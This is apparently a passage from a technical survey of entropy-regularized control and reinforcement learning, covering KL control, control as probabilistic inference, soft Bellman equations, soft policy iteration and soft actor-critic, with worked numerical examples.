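Control must therefore act in the same directions as the noise, and the control cost must be higher in directions where the noise is small. Over a short time h, a push u shifts the distribution of the next position by hu without changing its spread. Todorov shows that the KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is hu²/(2ν), so β times this divergence equals the effort cost ½Ru²h when β = νR. The same push produces a larger divergence when there is less noise, and an infinite divergence when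 there is none.

For an object steered by a force, the condition allows random forces but not random jumps in position. It excludes disturbances that the controls cannot produce, and Todorov considers this a more significant limitation than the KL form of the cost. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, reviews attempts to lift the requirement that a problem's equations be linearizable and concludes that none is satisfactory.

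The linear equation also has a solution in the form of an average over uncontrolled paths:

ψ(x, t) = E[exp(−(φ(x_T) + ∫ V dt)/β)].

A computer can estimate the cost-to-go by simulating the uncontrolled system and weighting each path by the exponential of minus its cost. The best control is the average of the paths' initial random pushes, weighted the same way. But most simulated paths may be useless. In Kappen's test, a particle had to pass through one of two openings in a wall, and estimates of the cost-to-go from 100,000 uncontrolled paths were off by as much as 6. Guiding the simulation along good noise-free paths and correcting the weights reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with 100 paths per starting point.

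Better guidance helps because it makes the path weights more equal. Suppose the total cost of a path includes β times the log-ratio of its probabilities with and without control. Stamatescu (2026), in *The response field approach to path integral control*, notes that this total is not random under the optimal control. Likewise, in the one-step problem, r(a) − β log[target(a)/ref(a)] equals β log Z for every action.

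Kappen also showed that noise can change which plan is optimal. With two narrow openings at equal distances from the center, the optimal controller steers toward the middle while more than 1/ν units of time remain, because noise may still carry the particle toward either opening. It commits to one opening only after that. Engineers now use path-integral methods to control physical machines in real time. Patil describes a four-legged robot with a path-integral controller that ran at 100 updates per second.

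### From KL control to an optimality variable

Multiplying the transition probabilities of Todorov's optimal controller along a path cancels all the z terms except those at the ends. The probability of a path from x₀ is then proportional to

Π_t p(x_{t+1} | x_t) × exp(−Σ_t q(x_t)).

This is Bayes' rule, with the passive dynamics as the prior and exp(−q) as the likelihood of an observation at each step. Finding the optimal controller amounts to computing a posterior over paths. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) used this connection to apply approximate inference to a block-stacking task and a cooperative game that were too large to solve exactly.

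Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, applied the same idea to ordinary Markov decision processes. They introduced a binary variable for each step that equals 1 if the agent achieves the task, with probability exp(−cost). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a widely used tutorial, calls it an optimality variable, O_t, and defines it by

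P(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)/α).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this definition requires rewards of at most zero. Levine notes that subtracting the maximum reward, or treating the exponential as an unnormalized weight, leaves the resulting policy unchanged.

Suppose the agent initially chooses actions uniformly at random, and then condition on O_t = 1 at every step. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an action is proportional to the probability that all the remaining steps succeed after it. Let Q(s, a) be α times the logarithm of that probability. The posterior policy and, apart from a constant due to the uniform prior, the state value V(s) then follow from Q as in the causal-entropy recursion. Since the probability of future success is an average over next states,

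Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/α).

If each action leads to a single next state with certainty, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving r(s, a) + V(s′), as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With random transitions they do not cancel, and the formula favors actions with a small chance of a very good outcome. Maximizing causal entropy avoids this problem because its recursion averages V directly.

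### A sure reward against a coin toss

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 4 or toss a fair coin that pays 5 or 0. The coin pays 2.5 on average, so the sure reward is clearly better in expectation. At a temperature of 1, however, exact inference gives the coin a value of

log(0.5e⁵ + 0.5e⁰) ≈ 4.31,

which is higher than 4. The posterior policy tosses the coin 58% of the time.

Bayes' rule correctly identifies the action that a successful agent probably took, but that is not necessarily the action an agent should take. Subtracting the maximum reward of 5 makes the probability of success e⁻¹, or about 0.37, for the sure reward. For the coin, it is 1 if the coin pays and e⁻⁵ if it does not, or about 0.50 on average. An agent that chose at random and then succeeded is therefore more likely to have tossed the coin. But conditioning on success also changes the coin's odds. In the posterior,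 the coin pays 5 with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or about 0.993, whereas the real coin pays half the time under any policy.

The value 4.31 would be correct for one of Todorov's controllers, which can bias the coin. Raising the chance of winning to 0.993 gives an expected reward of 4.97 at a KL cost of 0.65. Levine explains that the formula gives the wrong value for an agent that cannot bias the coin.

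*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) treats Todorov's original problems as the risk-neutral case of a larger family that also includes risk-averse and risk-seeking problems. For an agent that cannot change the coin, the same log-average-exponential is a risk-seeking objective. At high temperatures it is roughly the mean reward plus the variance divided by 2α, so the more variable of two gambles with the same mean scores higher.

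As the temperature α approaches zero, the coin's value under exact inference approaches its best outcome, 5, and the agent almost always tosses it. Lowering the temperature therefore moves the policy away from the one that maximizes expected reward, although it usually brings a regularized policy closer. The table compares the exact posterior with a policy that values the coin at its true mean of 2.5.

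| Temperature α | Coin's value, exact posterior | Chance of tossing, exact posterior | Expected reward, exact posterior | Chance of tossing, true mean | Expected reward, true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.81 | 0.47 | 3.29 | 0.46 | 3.31 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 0.58 | 3.13 | 0.18 | 3.73 |
| 0.1 | 4.93 | 0.9999 | 2.50 | 0.0000003 | 4.00 |

### Fixing the dynamics

Levine repairs the fault with variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions. For any distribution q over trajectories τ,

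log P(O = 1) ≥ E_q[log P(O = 1, τ) − log q(τ)],

where O = 1 means that every step succeeds. The difference between the two sides is the reverse KL divergence from q to the posterior. If q can be any distribution, the best choice is the posterior itself, including its biased coin. Levine instead requires q to use the true starting distribution and transition probabilities, so that only the policy can vary:

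q(τ) = P(s₁) Π_t π(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The true transition probabilities now appear in both logarithms and cancel. Multiplying what remains by α gives, up to a constant,

E_π[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t))].

This is the maximum-entropy objective. Its recursion averages the values of the next states, as with causal entropy, so tossing the coin is again worth 2.5. At a temperature of 1, the agent tosses it 18% of the time.

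The repaired policy is a worse approximation to the posterior. With a uniform prior over the two options, log P(O = 1) is about 4.17 in the original reward units, while the best bound with a fixed coin is about 3.51. Letting q change the coin would close the 0.66 gap but bring back the excessive gambling. The reduction in gambling comes from fixing the dynamics, so other variational approximations may not share it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that if q instead treats the transition probabilities and the states as independent, the inferred dynamics are again biased toward high-value states.

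The repair also assumes known transition probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticizes the framework for leaving out the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

Rawlik and colleagues had also kept the true dynamics, and they showed two ways to recover the original objective, which has no entropy bonus. The first uses a uniform prior policy and searches only deterministic policies. The entropy term is then always zero, so the best approximation to the posterior is the policy with the lowest expected cost, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. The second allows random policies, which makes each step solvable in closed form, and uses the result as the prior for the next round. They proved that the expected cost falls every time the policy changes. In the coin example at a temperature of 1, each round multiplies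 the odds of tossing by e⁻¹·⁵, and after four rounds the agent tosses the coin about once in 400 trials. Repeating the exact conditioning instead would multiply the odds by about 1.37 each time, until the agent almost always tossed the coin.

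## Soft Bellman equations and soft policy iteration

With the dynamics held fixed, the causal-entropy recursion works backward from the last step. If a task has no last step, the recursion becomes a set of equations in which each state's value depends on the values of the states that may follow it, possibly including itself. These soft Bellman equations have exactly one solution if the discount factor is below 1.

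### Soft values of a policy and of the optimum

The soft value of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards and entropy bonuses from that state onward:

V^π(s) = E_π[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))) | s₀ = s].

The soft Q-value of an action is its reward plus the discounted soft value of the states it leads to:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

Q^π leaves out the entropy at s itself, which does not depend on the action that the agent ends up taking. Adding it back gives

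V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [Q^π(s, a) − α log π(a | s)].

These definitions apply to any policy, good or bad. At the optimum, the values and the policy satisfy the same formulas as in the causal-entropy recursion:

V*(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q*(s, a)/α),

π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/α).

For a policy that is not the softmax of its own Q-values, the log-sum-exp of Q^π is higher than V^π. With a KL penalty, the optimal value becomes V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β). If π_ref is uniform over k actions and β = α, every state's value is lower by (α log k)/(1 − γ) than with the entropy bonus.

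### The soft backup is a contraction

A backup computes a new value for every state from the current guesses about the next states. Given a guess V, let Q_V(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The soft backup is

(TV)(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_V(s, a)/α),

and the backup for a fixed policy is

(T_π V)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [Q_V(s, a) − α log π(a | s)].

TV is the maximum of T_π V over all policies, and the softmax of Q_V attains it. Both facts follow from the solution of the one-step problem.

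Suppose two guesses V₁ and V₂ differ by at most c in any state. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so Q_V₁ ≤ Q_V₂ + γc for every state and action. Adding γc to every Q-value multiplies the sum of exponentials by exp(γc/α), which adds γc to α times its logarithm. So TV₁ ≤ TV₂ + γc. The same argument with the guesses swapped gives TV₂ ≤ TV₁ + γc, so TV₁ and TV₂ differ by at most γc in any state.

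The soft Bellman backup is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two value functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ < 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly, which is called soft value iteration, converges to that point from any starting value function. With γ = 0.9, 100 backups reduce the largest error to less than 0.003% of its initial size.

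*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the fixed point V* is also the optimal soft value. For any policy π, V* = TV* ≥ T_π V*. T_π is monotone (if V ≥ W, then T_π V ≥ T_π W), so applying it repeatedly preserves the inequality. T_π is also a contraction with fixed point V^π, so the repeated applications converge to V^π, and V* ≥ V^π. The softmax of Q* attains V*, because for that policy T_π V* = TV* = V*.

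### Soft policy iteration

Soft policy iteration starts from any policy that gives every action some probability and alternates between two steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Compute V^π and Q^π for the current policy. Its entropies are known numbers, so this means solving one linear system.
2. **Improvement.** In every state, replace π(· | s) with the softmax of Q^π(s, ·)/α.

The improvement step never lowers the soft value of any state. Let π′ be the new policy. In the one-step problem, any distribution scores below the optimum by the coefficient times its KL divergence from the target. The old policy's score is V^π(s) and the target is π′, so

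(T_π′ V^π)(s) = V^π(s) + α KL(π(· | s) ‖ π′(· | s)) ≥ V^π(s).

This is the gain from using the new policy for one step and the old one afterward. Each further application of T_π′ uses the new policy for one more step, and the value never falls. The values converge to V^π′, so V^π′ ≥ V^π in every state. If the gain is zero in every state, then π′ = π, so π is the softmax of its own Q-values and therefore optimal.

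*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proved convergence from this improvement property. The soft values rise each round and cannot exceed a finite bound, so they converge, and a policy that the improvement step leaves unchanged must be optimal. (The paper's proof of the evaluation step omits a factor of γ before the next state's entropy, which does not affect the result.) Since V^π′ ≥ T_π′ V^π = TV^π, one round of policy iteration gets at least as close to V* as one soft backup, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

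Haarnoja and colleagues also state the theorem for restricted policy families, where the improvement step chooses the policy in the family closest to the softmax in reverse KL. The argument works state by state, so it requires that the choice in one state doesn't limit the choice in another. A neural network uses the same parameters in all states, so an update that helps in one state may hurt in another.

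Geist and colleagues treat value iteration and policy iteration as two ends of a range defined by how many times an algorithm applies T_π between improvements, from once (value iteration) to infinitely many times (policy iteration). They also bound how errors in policy improvement and evaluation accumulate. The bound has the same form as for unregularized problems, so, as they point out, it does not explain why regularized algorithms often do well in practice.

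### Two rounds by hand

Suppose an agent in state A or B can stay or switch. Staying in A pays 1, staying in B pays 3, and switching pays nothing. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 1, and start with the uniform policy, whose entropy is log 2 in both states. Its soft values satisfy

V(A) = 0.5 + log 2 + 0.5 [0.5 V(A) + 0.5 V(B)],

V(B) = 1.5 + log 2 + 0.5 [0.5 V(A) + 0.5 V(B)].

The solution is V(A) = 1.5 + 2 log 2 ≈ 2.886 and V(B) ≈ 3.886. In A, staying has value 1 + 0.5 × 2.886 = 2.443 and switching has value 0.5 × 3.886 = 1.943. The difference is 0.5, so the probability of staying is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.622. In B, the difference is 3.5, so the probability of staying is 0.971.

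The new policy's entropies are 0.663 in A and 0.132 in B. In the second round, the equations are therefore

V(A) = 0.622 + 0.663 + 0.5 [0.622 V(A) + 0.378 V(B)],

V(B) = 2.912 + 0.132 + 0.5 [0.029 V(A) + 0.971 V(B)].

Now V(A) ≈ 3.515 and V(B) ≈ 6.016. Staying in A is worth 2.757 and switching is worth 3.008, so the preference reverses. The first round favored staying in A because the uniform policy left B half the time, which made B look less valuable than it was.

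| Policy | V(A) | V(B) | Chance of staying in A | Chance of staying in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.886 | 3.886 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After round 1 | 3.515 | 6.016 | 0.622 | 0.971 |
| After round 2 | 3.608 | 6.029 | 0.438 | 0.986 |
| Soft optimum | 3.608 | 6.029 | 0.448 | 0.985 |

The theorem guarantees only that the largest error halves each round, but here it falls from 2.1 to 0.09 and then to 0.0003. Policy iteration converges this fast near the optimum because it is Newton's method for V = TV. The backup T_π′ is the tangent to T at the current values, and the evaluation step finds the fixed point of that tangent.

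### How much reward the soft optimum gives up

Let R^π be the ordinary discounted reward of a policy, without entropy. Let π° be a policy that maximizes R, and let π* be the soft optimum. With k actions, the entropy at each step lies between 0 and log k, so the discounted total of the bonuses lies between 0 and α log k/(1 − γ). In every state,

R^π° ≤ V^π° ≤ V^π* ≤ R^π* + α log k/(1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, the second because π* has the highest soft value, and the third because the bonuses have a maximum. The soft optimum therefore loses at most α log k/(1 − γ) in ordinary reward.

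In the two-state problem this bound is about 1.39. The best ordinary policy has a return of 3 from A and 6 from B, while the soft optimum has returns of about 2.66 and 5.87, so the losses are 0.34 and 0.13. Using the discounted entropy that π* actually collects in the last step of the proof gives a sharper bound, which limits the losses to 0.94 from A and 0.16 from B.

With many actions, the loss can be a large fraction of the general bound. Suppose a single state has 1,000 actions, and one gives a reward 5.4α higher than each of the others. The soft-optimal policy picks that action only 18% of the time and loses about 4.4α per step, compared with a bound of 6.9α. A temperature that works well with a few actions may therefore be too high with thousands.

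Regularization can make planning easier. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill et al., 2019) gives an algorithm that estimates the soft value of a single state by querying a simulator. Because log-sum-exp is smooth, a linear approximation around rough Q-values has an error proportional to the square of the error in those Q-values. The slopes of this approximation are the softmax probabilities, so the algorithm can correct it by sampling a single action from them and looking further ahead. It needs about 1/ε⁴ queries for an accuracy of ε, up to logarithmic factors. Grill and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a polynomial worst-case guarantee for the unregularized value. Their own guarantee weakens as α approaches zero, because log-sum-exp then approaches the maximum, which is not smooth.

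### Future entropy, current entropy and softmax exploration

Soft policy iteration includes the entropy of later decisions in the value of the current one. Two other common methods also produce softmax policies but use ordinary values, which leave out that entropy.

Many policy-gradient algorithms, such as A3C, estimate how an action affects future reward, then add a term to the current update only, which raises the policy's entropy in the states the agent has just visited. Haarnoja and colleagues describe this as using entropy as a regularizer instead of maximizing it. If the policy has separate parameters for each state and visits every state, the updates stop only when π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the policy's ordinary Q-value.

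Softmax exploration with Q-learning uses randomness only to collect data. The agent samples actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), but each update uses the next state's highest Q-value as that state's value. The agent therefore learns the values of the best deterministic policy and can stop exploring once it has learned them.

Suppose an agent can go right, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or left, which gives no reward but leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. There is no discounting, and α = 1.

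| Method | Value of going left | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|
| Future entropy included in the value | log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Entropy bonus on the current update only | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Softmax exploration with Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the value includes future entropy, the second choice raises the value of left because the agent collects an entropy bonus there. When the bonus applies only to the current update, the second choice lowers the value of left because the agent will sometimes take the worse reward. Q-learning counts only the better reward, so left and right tie.

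### Why the Boltzmann average is unsafe

The Boltzmann average of a set of Q-values weights each by its softmax probability:

B(Q) = Σ_a Q(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α).

It looks like a natural value for a softmax policy, and it equals log-sum-exp minus α times the policy's entropy. But without the entropy, the backup may not be a contraction. The derivative of log-sum-exp with respect to Q(a) is the softmax probability p(a). The derivatives are never negative and sum to 1, so the result cannot change by more than the largest change in the Q-values. For the Boltzmann average, the derivative is

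p(a) [1 + (Q(a) − B)/α],

which can be negative or greater than 1. Suppose α = 1 and one of two actions is worth 0. Raising the other from 2 to 3 raises the average from 1.76 to 2.86, an increase of 1.10, and a discount factor of 0.98 does not bring that below 1. Raising the other action from −3 to −1 lowers the average from −0.14 to −0.27, because the agent takes the poor action more often. The proofs for the soft backup rely on better Q-values never giving a lower state value, so they fail here.

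As a result, the equations may have several solutions. Suppose that in a single state the agent can quit, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the task, or continue, which gives a reward of 0.2 and returns to the same state. With γ = 0.98 and α = 1, repeated Boltzmann backups can settle on a value for continuing of either 0.52 or 9.98. At 0.52, the agent continues only 63% of the time, so it collects little reward, and 0.52 is the correct value for that policy. At 9.98, it almost never quits, and that value is also correct for its policy. Backups that start below about 2.99 converge to 0.52, and those that start above it converge to 9.98. Adding an entropy bonus only to the current update leaves the solutions unchanged. The soft backup has only one solution, at about 10.0.

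Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believed was the first example of two fixed points under Boltzmann backups. Their problem has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98, and both fixed points exist over a range of temperatures. They also ran SARSA, which learns the ordinary values of the policy it follows and whose average update, with a softmax policy, is a Boltzmann backup. At a temperature of about 0.06, the estimates never settled because noise kept moving them between the two fixed points.

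Asadi and Littman proposed the mellowmax operator, which is log-sum-exp minus α log k. It gives the optimal value under a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, so its backup is a contraction. Using it with SARSA requires a policy whose expected Q-value, without the KL penalty, equals the mellowmax value. They constructed such a policy by choosing a separate softmax temperature in each state, and they state that SARSA with this policy converges to a unique fixed point.

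Although Boltzmann backups lack a guarantee, *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that they can improve the test scores of deep Q-networks when they replace the maximum in the learning targets.

### Learning from samples

Exact backups require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks. Soft Q-learning uses observed transitions instead. After going from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it moves Q(s, a) toward

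r + γ α log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α).

Fox, Pakman and Tishby introduced an early version of the soft Bellman equation in 2016 under the name G-learning. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains that G-learning was meant to reduce the bias that noisy estimates cause in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.5 on average, so taking the maximum overestimates the state's value. With a KL penalty toward the uniform policy and β = 1, the average soft value is only 0.22.

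Nachum and colleagues contributed a condition that links values and policy along any path. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives, for every state and action,

V*(s) = r(s, a) − α log π*(a | s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′).

In the two-state problem, staying in A gives 1 − log 0.448 + 0.5 × 3.608 ≈ 3.608, and switching gives −log 0.552 + 0.5 × 6.029 ≈ 3.608. Conversely, any V and π that satisfy the equation everywhere are optimal. Solving the equation for π(a | s) and summing over actions shows that V is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values computed from V, so V must be the fixed point of the soft backup.

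If transitions are deterministic, adding up the equation along a path of n steps cancels the values in between:

V*(s₀) − γⁿ V*(sₙ) = Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π*(aₜ | sₜ)], summed over t = 0, …, n − 1.

This multi-step equation holds even if the actions along the path are bad. Ordinary Q-learning has no such equation, because the rewards that follow a suboptimal action do not add up to the optimal value. Path consistency learning trains a policy and a value function to reduce the squared difference between the equation's two sides, using both new and stored experience. Nachum and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed actor-critic and Q-learning baselines on several benchmarks. When transitions are random, squaring the error from a single sampled path gives a biased estimate, as it also does in Q-learning.

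*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) relates the condition to a game in which an opponent can lower the rewards of the actions the agent favors but is penalized for doing so. At equilibrium, every action is equally good for the agent. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) defines an action's soft advantage as Q^π(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − V^π(s). By the same condition, it is zero for every action at the optimum, so if the values are exact, the noise in sampled policy gradients disappears as the policy approaches the optimum.

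Schulman and colleagues showed that soft Q-learning and policy-gradient methods can make the same updates. In the one-step case with an entropy bonus, let q(a) be the learned Q-values, v their log-sum-exp and π their softmax, so that q(a) = v + α log π(a). Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(q(a) − r)², whose gradient is

(q(a) − r) (∇v + α ∇log π(a)).

Now average over actions sampled from π, and let J = E_π[r] + α H(π). The average of q(a) − r is v − J. The constant v drops out of the second product because the average of ∇log π(a) is zero, and what remains is −α∇J. The expected gradient is therefore

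(v − J) ∇v − α ∇J.

Descending this gradient moves v toward the policy's current score and changes the policy in the direction that raises that score, as an actor-critic method does. Levine explains that the additional ∇v term is needed because adding the same constant to every Q-value does not change the policy.

Schulman and colleagues extended the equivalence between soft Q-learning and policy gradient methods to problems with many steps. The equivalence helps explain why Q-learning can produce good policies even when its Q-values are inaccurate. It is exact only when actions are sampled from the current policy, so it does not cover learning from stored experience. On Atari games, they found that the regularized versions of both methods performed as well as the standard ones or slightly better. They also built a Q-learning method that learned in nearly the same way as A3C.

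*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) extended soft Q-learning to continuous actions, where the sum over actions becomes an integral and sampling actions in proportion to exp(Q/α) is hard. The paper trained a second neural network to turn random noise into actions with approximately the right distribution. This network can represent several separate good actions, which a single Gaussian cannot. The Q-function still estimates the optimal soft values, not the values of the policy that the network represents. Haarnoja and colleagues later pointed out that convergence therefore depends on how accurately the network samples.

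## Soft actor-critic and the choice of temperature

Soft policy iteration needs known transition probabilities and a separate Q-value for every state and action. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in January 2018, replaces both of its steps with small gradient updates to neural networks and learns from sampled transitions. One network, the actor, is a policy for continuous actions such as motor commands, and two others, the critics, estimate its soft Q-values. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, December 2018) gave the algorithm its usual form by dropping a separate network for state values and adding automatic tuning of the temperature.

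### From soft policy iteration to gradient steps

SAC stores up to a million transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of 256. It can reuse transitions from older policies because a soft Q-value describes what happens after a given action, whichever policy chose it. Only the next action, at s′, has to come from the current policy.

The evaluation step becomes a regression. Each critic moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

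y = r + γ [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)],

where a′ is a fresh sample from the current policy. The logarithm gives a one-sample estimate of the entropy bonus. Q₁ and Q₂ here are slow-moving copies of the critics, which keep the target from shifting with every update.

The policy update tends to pick actions whose estimated values are too high, which causes the same overestimation that affects Q-learning. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates counters this. Haarnoja and colleagues found that soft actor-critic could learn to control even a humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but trained much faster with two.

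The ideal new policy in the improvement step is exp(Q/α)/Z, but with continuous actions Z is an integral that is hard to compute. SAC restricts the policy to a Gaussian and reduces its reverse KL divergence from this target. By the identity from the one-step problem, this is equivalent to lowering the average of α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a), which can be computed without Z.

To differentiate this average, SAC uses the reparameterization trick. The policy network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each action dimension, and the sample is u = m + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. With ε held fixed, the sample is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so the gradient can pass through the critic and give the direction in which to move the action. This gradient estimate is less noisy than one that weights the gradient of log π by the value of each sample.

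Motors have limits and Gaussians do not, so SAC applies a = tanh(u), which keeps every action between −1 and 1. The squashing changes the probability density, and the correct logarithm is

log π(a | s) = log N(u; m, σ²) − Σᵢ log(1 − tanh² uᵢ).

Without the second term, the agent could collect a large entropy bonus by spreading u far beyond the limits, where tanh is flat and the actions barely differ.

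### One update in order

SAC usually makes one update after each step in the environment:

1. **Sample.** Draw a batch of transitions from the replay buffer.
2. **Critics.** Compute y for each transition and take a gradient step on each critic's squared error.
3. **Policy.** Sample new actions in the stored states and take a gradient step on α log π − Q, again with the smaller of the two Q-values.
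4. **Temperature.** Raise α if the policy's average entropy is below a chosen target, and lower it if it is above.
5. **Target copies.** Move the slow copies 0.5% of the way toward the current critics.

Suppose a transition has a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2. At s′ the policy outputs a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the sampled noise is 1. Then u = 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9 and a′ = tanh(u) ≈ 0.716. The Gaussian log-density is about −0.503 and the tanh correction adds 0.720, so log π ≈ 0.217. If the two target critics' estimates for a′ are 10.0 and 10.6, the target uses the smaller one and equals 1 + 0.99 × (10.0 − 0.2 × 0.217) ≈ 10.86.

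### Reward scale and temperature are one setting

As in the one-step problem, multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by 10, because either change gives the same Q/α. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, rescaling the rewards does not affect which policy is best. (The equivalence applies to the objective. Training can still differ, because the critics must fit larger numbers.)

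The first version of SAC fixed α at 1 and tuned the reward scale for each task. Haarnoja and colleagues used a scale of 5 for four simulated robots, 10 for one humanoid and 20 for another, which correspond to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. On a four-legged robot called Ant, a scale that was too small left the policy nearly uniform. A scale that was too large let the policy learn quickly at first, but it then became almost deterministic and got stuck at a poor solution. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning.

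A fixed temperature may also become unsuitable during training. As the policy improves, it collects more reward and the differences between Q-values can grow, so the same α allows less randomness than before.

### Deriving automatic tuning

Haarnoja and colleagues removed the reward scale from the list of settings by fixing the entropy instead of the temperature. The problem becomes

maximize E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)] ≥ H̄ at every step t,

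where H̄ is the target entropy. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

At the last step, with H(π) as the average entropy, the constrained maximum equals

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of { E[r] + α (H(π) − H̄) }.

For a given α, the inner maximization is the usual entropy-regularized problem, so the multiplier on the constraint is the temperature. The derivative of the inner maximum with respect to α is H(π) − H̄, evaluated at the best policy for that α. Gradient descent therefore lowers α when entropy is above the target and raises α when entropy is below the target. Earlier steps work the same way, with soft Q-values in place of rewards.

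In theory, the policy should fully adapt to each value of α before α changes again. SAC instead takes a single gradient step on the policy and a single step on α at each update, and it uses one α for all time steps. The convergence guarantee for such incomplete optimization assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method worked in practice.

In the earlier problem with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the optimal policy at α = 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.58. If 0.58 is the target, tuning settles at α = 0.1. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, it settles at α = 1, with the same policy.

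The constraint sets only a minimum entropy, but the usual tuning also removes any entropy above that minimum, because α keeps falling until the excess is gone. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) objects that SAC with this tuning therefore fails to maximize entropy as it is supposed to. Haarnoja and colleagues had expected the constraint to be binding anyway, since the policy with the highest reward is deterministic if the agent observes the full state.

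### Why minus the number of action dimensions?

Automatic tuning replaces the choice of temperature with the choice of a target entropy, H̄. The usual default is −dim(A), the negative of the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for a simulated robot with six motors. Haarnoja and colleagues list this default in a table of settings without deriving it.

The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution is negative when its density is high enough. For actions between −1 and 1, the highest possible entropy is log 2, or 0.69, per dimension. For lower values, the table gives the share of the range that a uniform distribution with the same entropy would cover, and the standard deviation that a Gaussian would have.

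| Entropy per dimension | Share of the range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | 30% | 0.15 |
| −1 | 18% | 0.09 |

Making the target proportional to the number of action dimensions is reasonable, because the entropies of independent dimensions add. The factor of −1 has no such justification, and its meaning depends on the units. If actions run from −2 to 2 and the density uses those units, an entropy of −1 corresponds to a uniform distribution over 9% of the range, compared with 18% for actions from −1 to 1. With a finite set of actions, entropy is never negative, so a negative target would drive α toward zero.

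Researchers now often choose other target entropies. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) got the best results with a target of 0 for walking and −dim(A)/2 for imitating human motion. Tuning the temperature toward these targets consistently worked better than fixing it. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses a target of −1.8 to train a simulated underwater vehicle and does not let α fall below 0.018. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the target entropy with a target standard deviation, which is easier to interpret and more consistent across tasks.

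### What a Gaussian policy cannot represent

The convergence theorem for soft policy iteration assumes finitely many actions, exact soft values and a policy update solved fully in each state, and SAC meets none of these conditions. Even with perfect critics, its policy may be unable to closely approximate the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α).

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and exp(Q/α) has two equal peaks, at actions of −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring the squashing, a Gaussian that covers just one peak has a reverse KL divergence from this target of about log 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian with the target's mean and variance has a divergence of about 3.7, because it often samples actions near 0, where the robot would hit the obstacle. SAC therefore tends to settle on one side, and the side may depend on where training started. This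 lowers the soft value by only 0.69α, but the agent stops trying the other side, so if the Q-values there were too low, it may never correct them.

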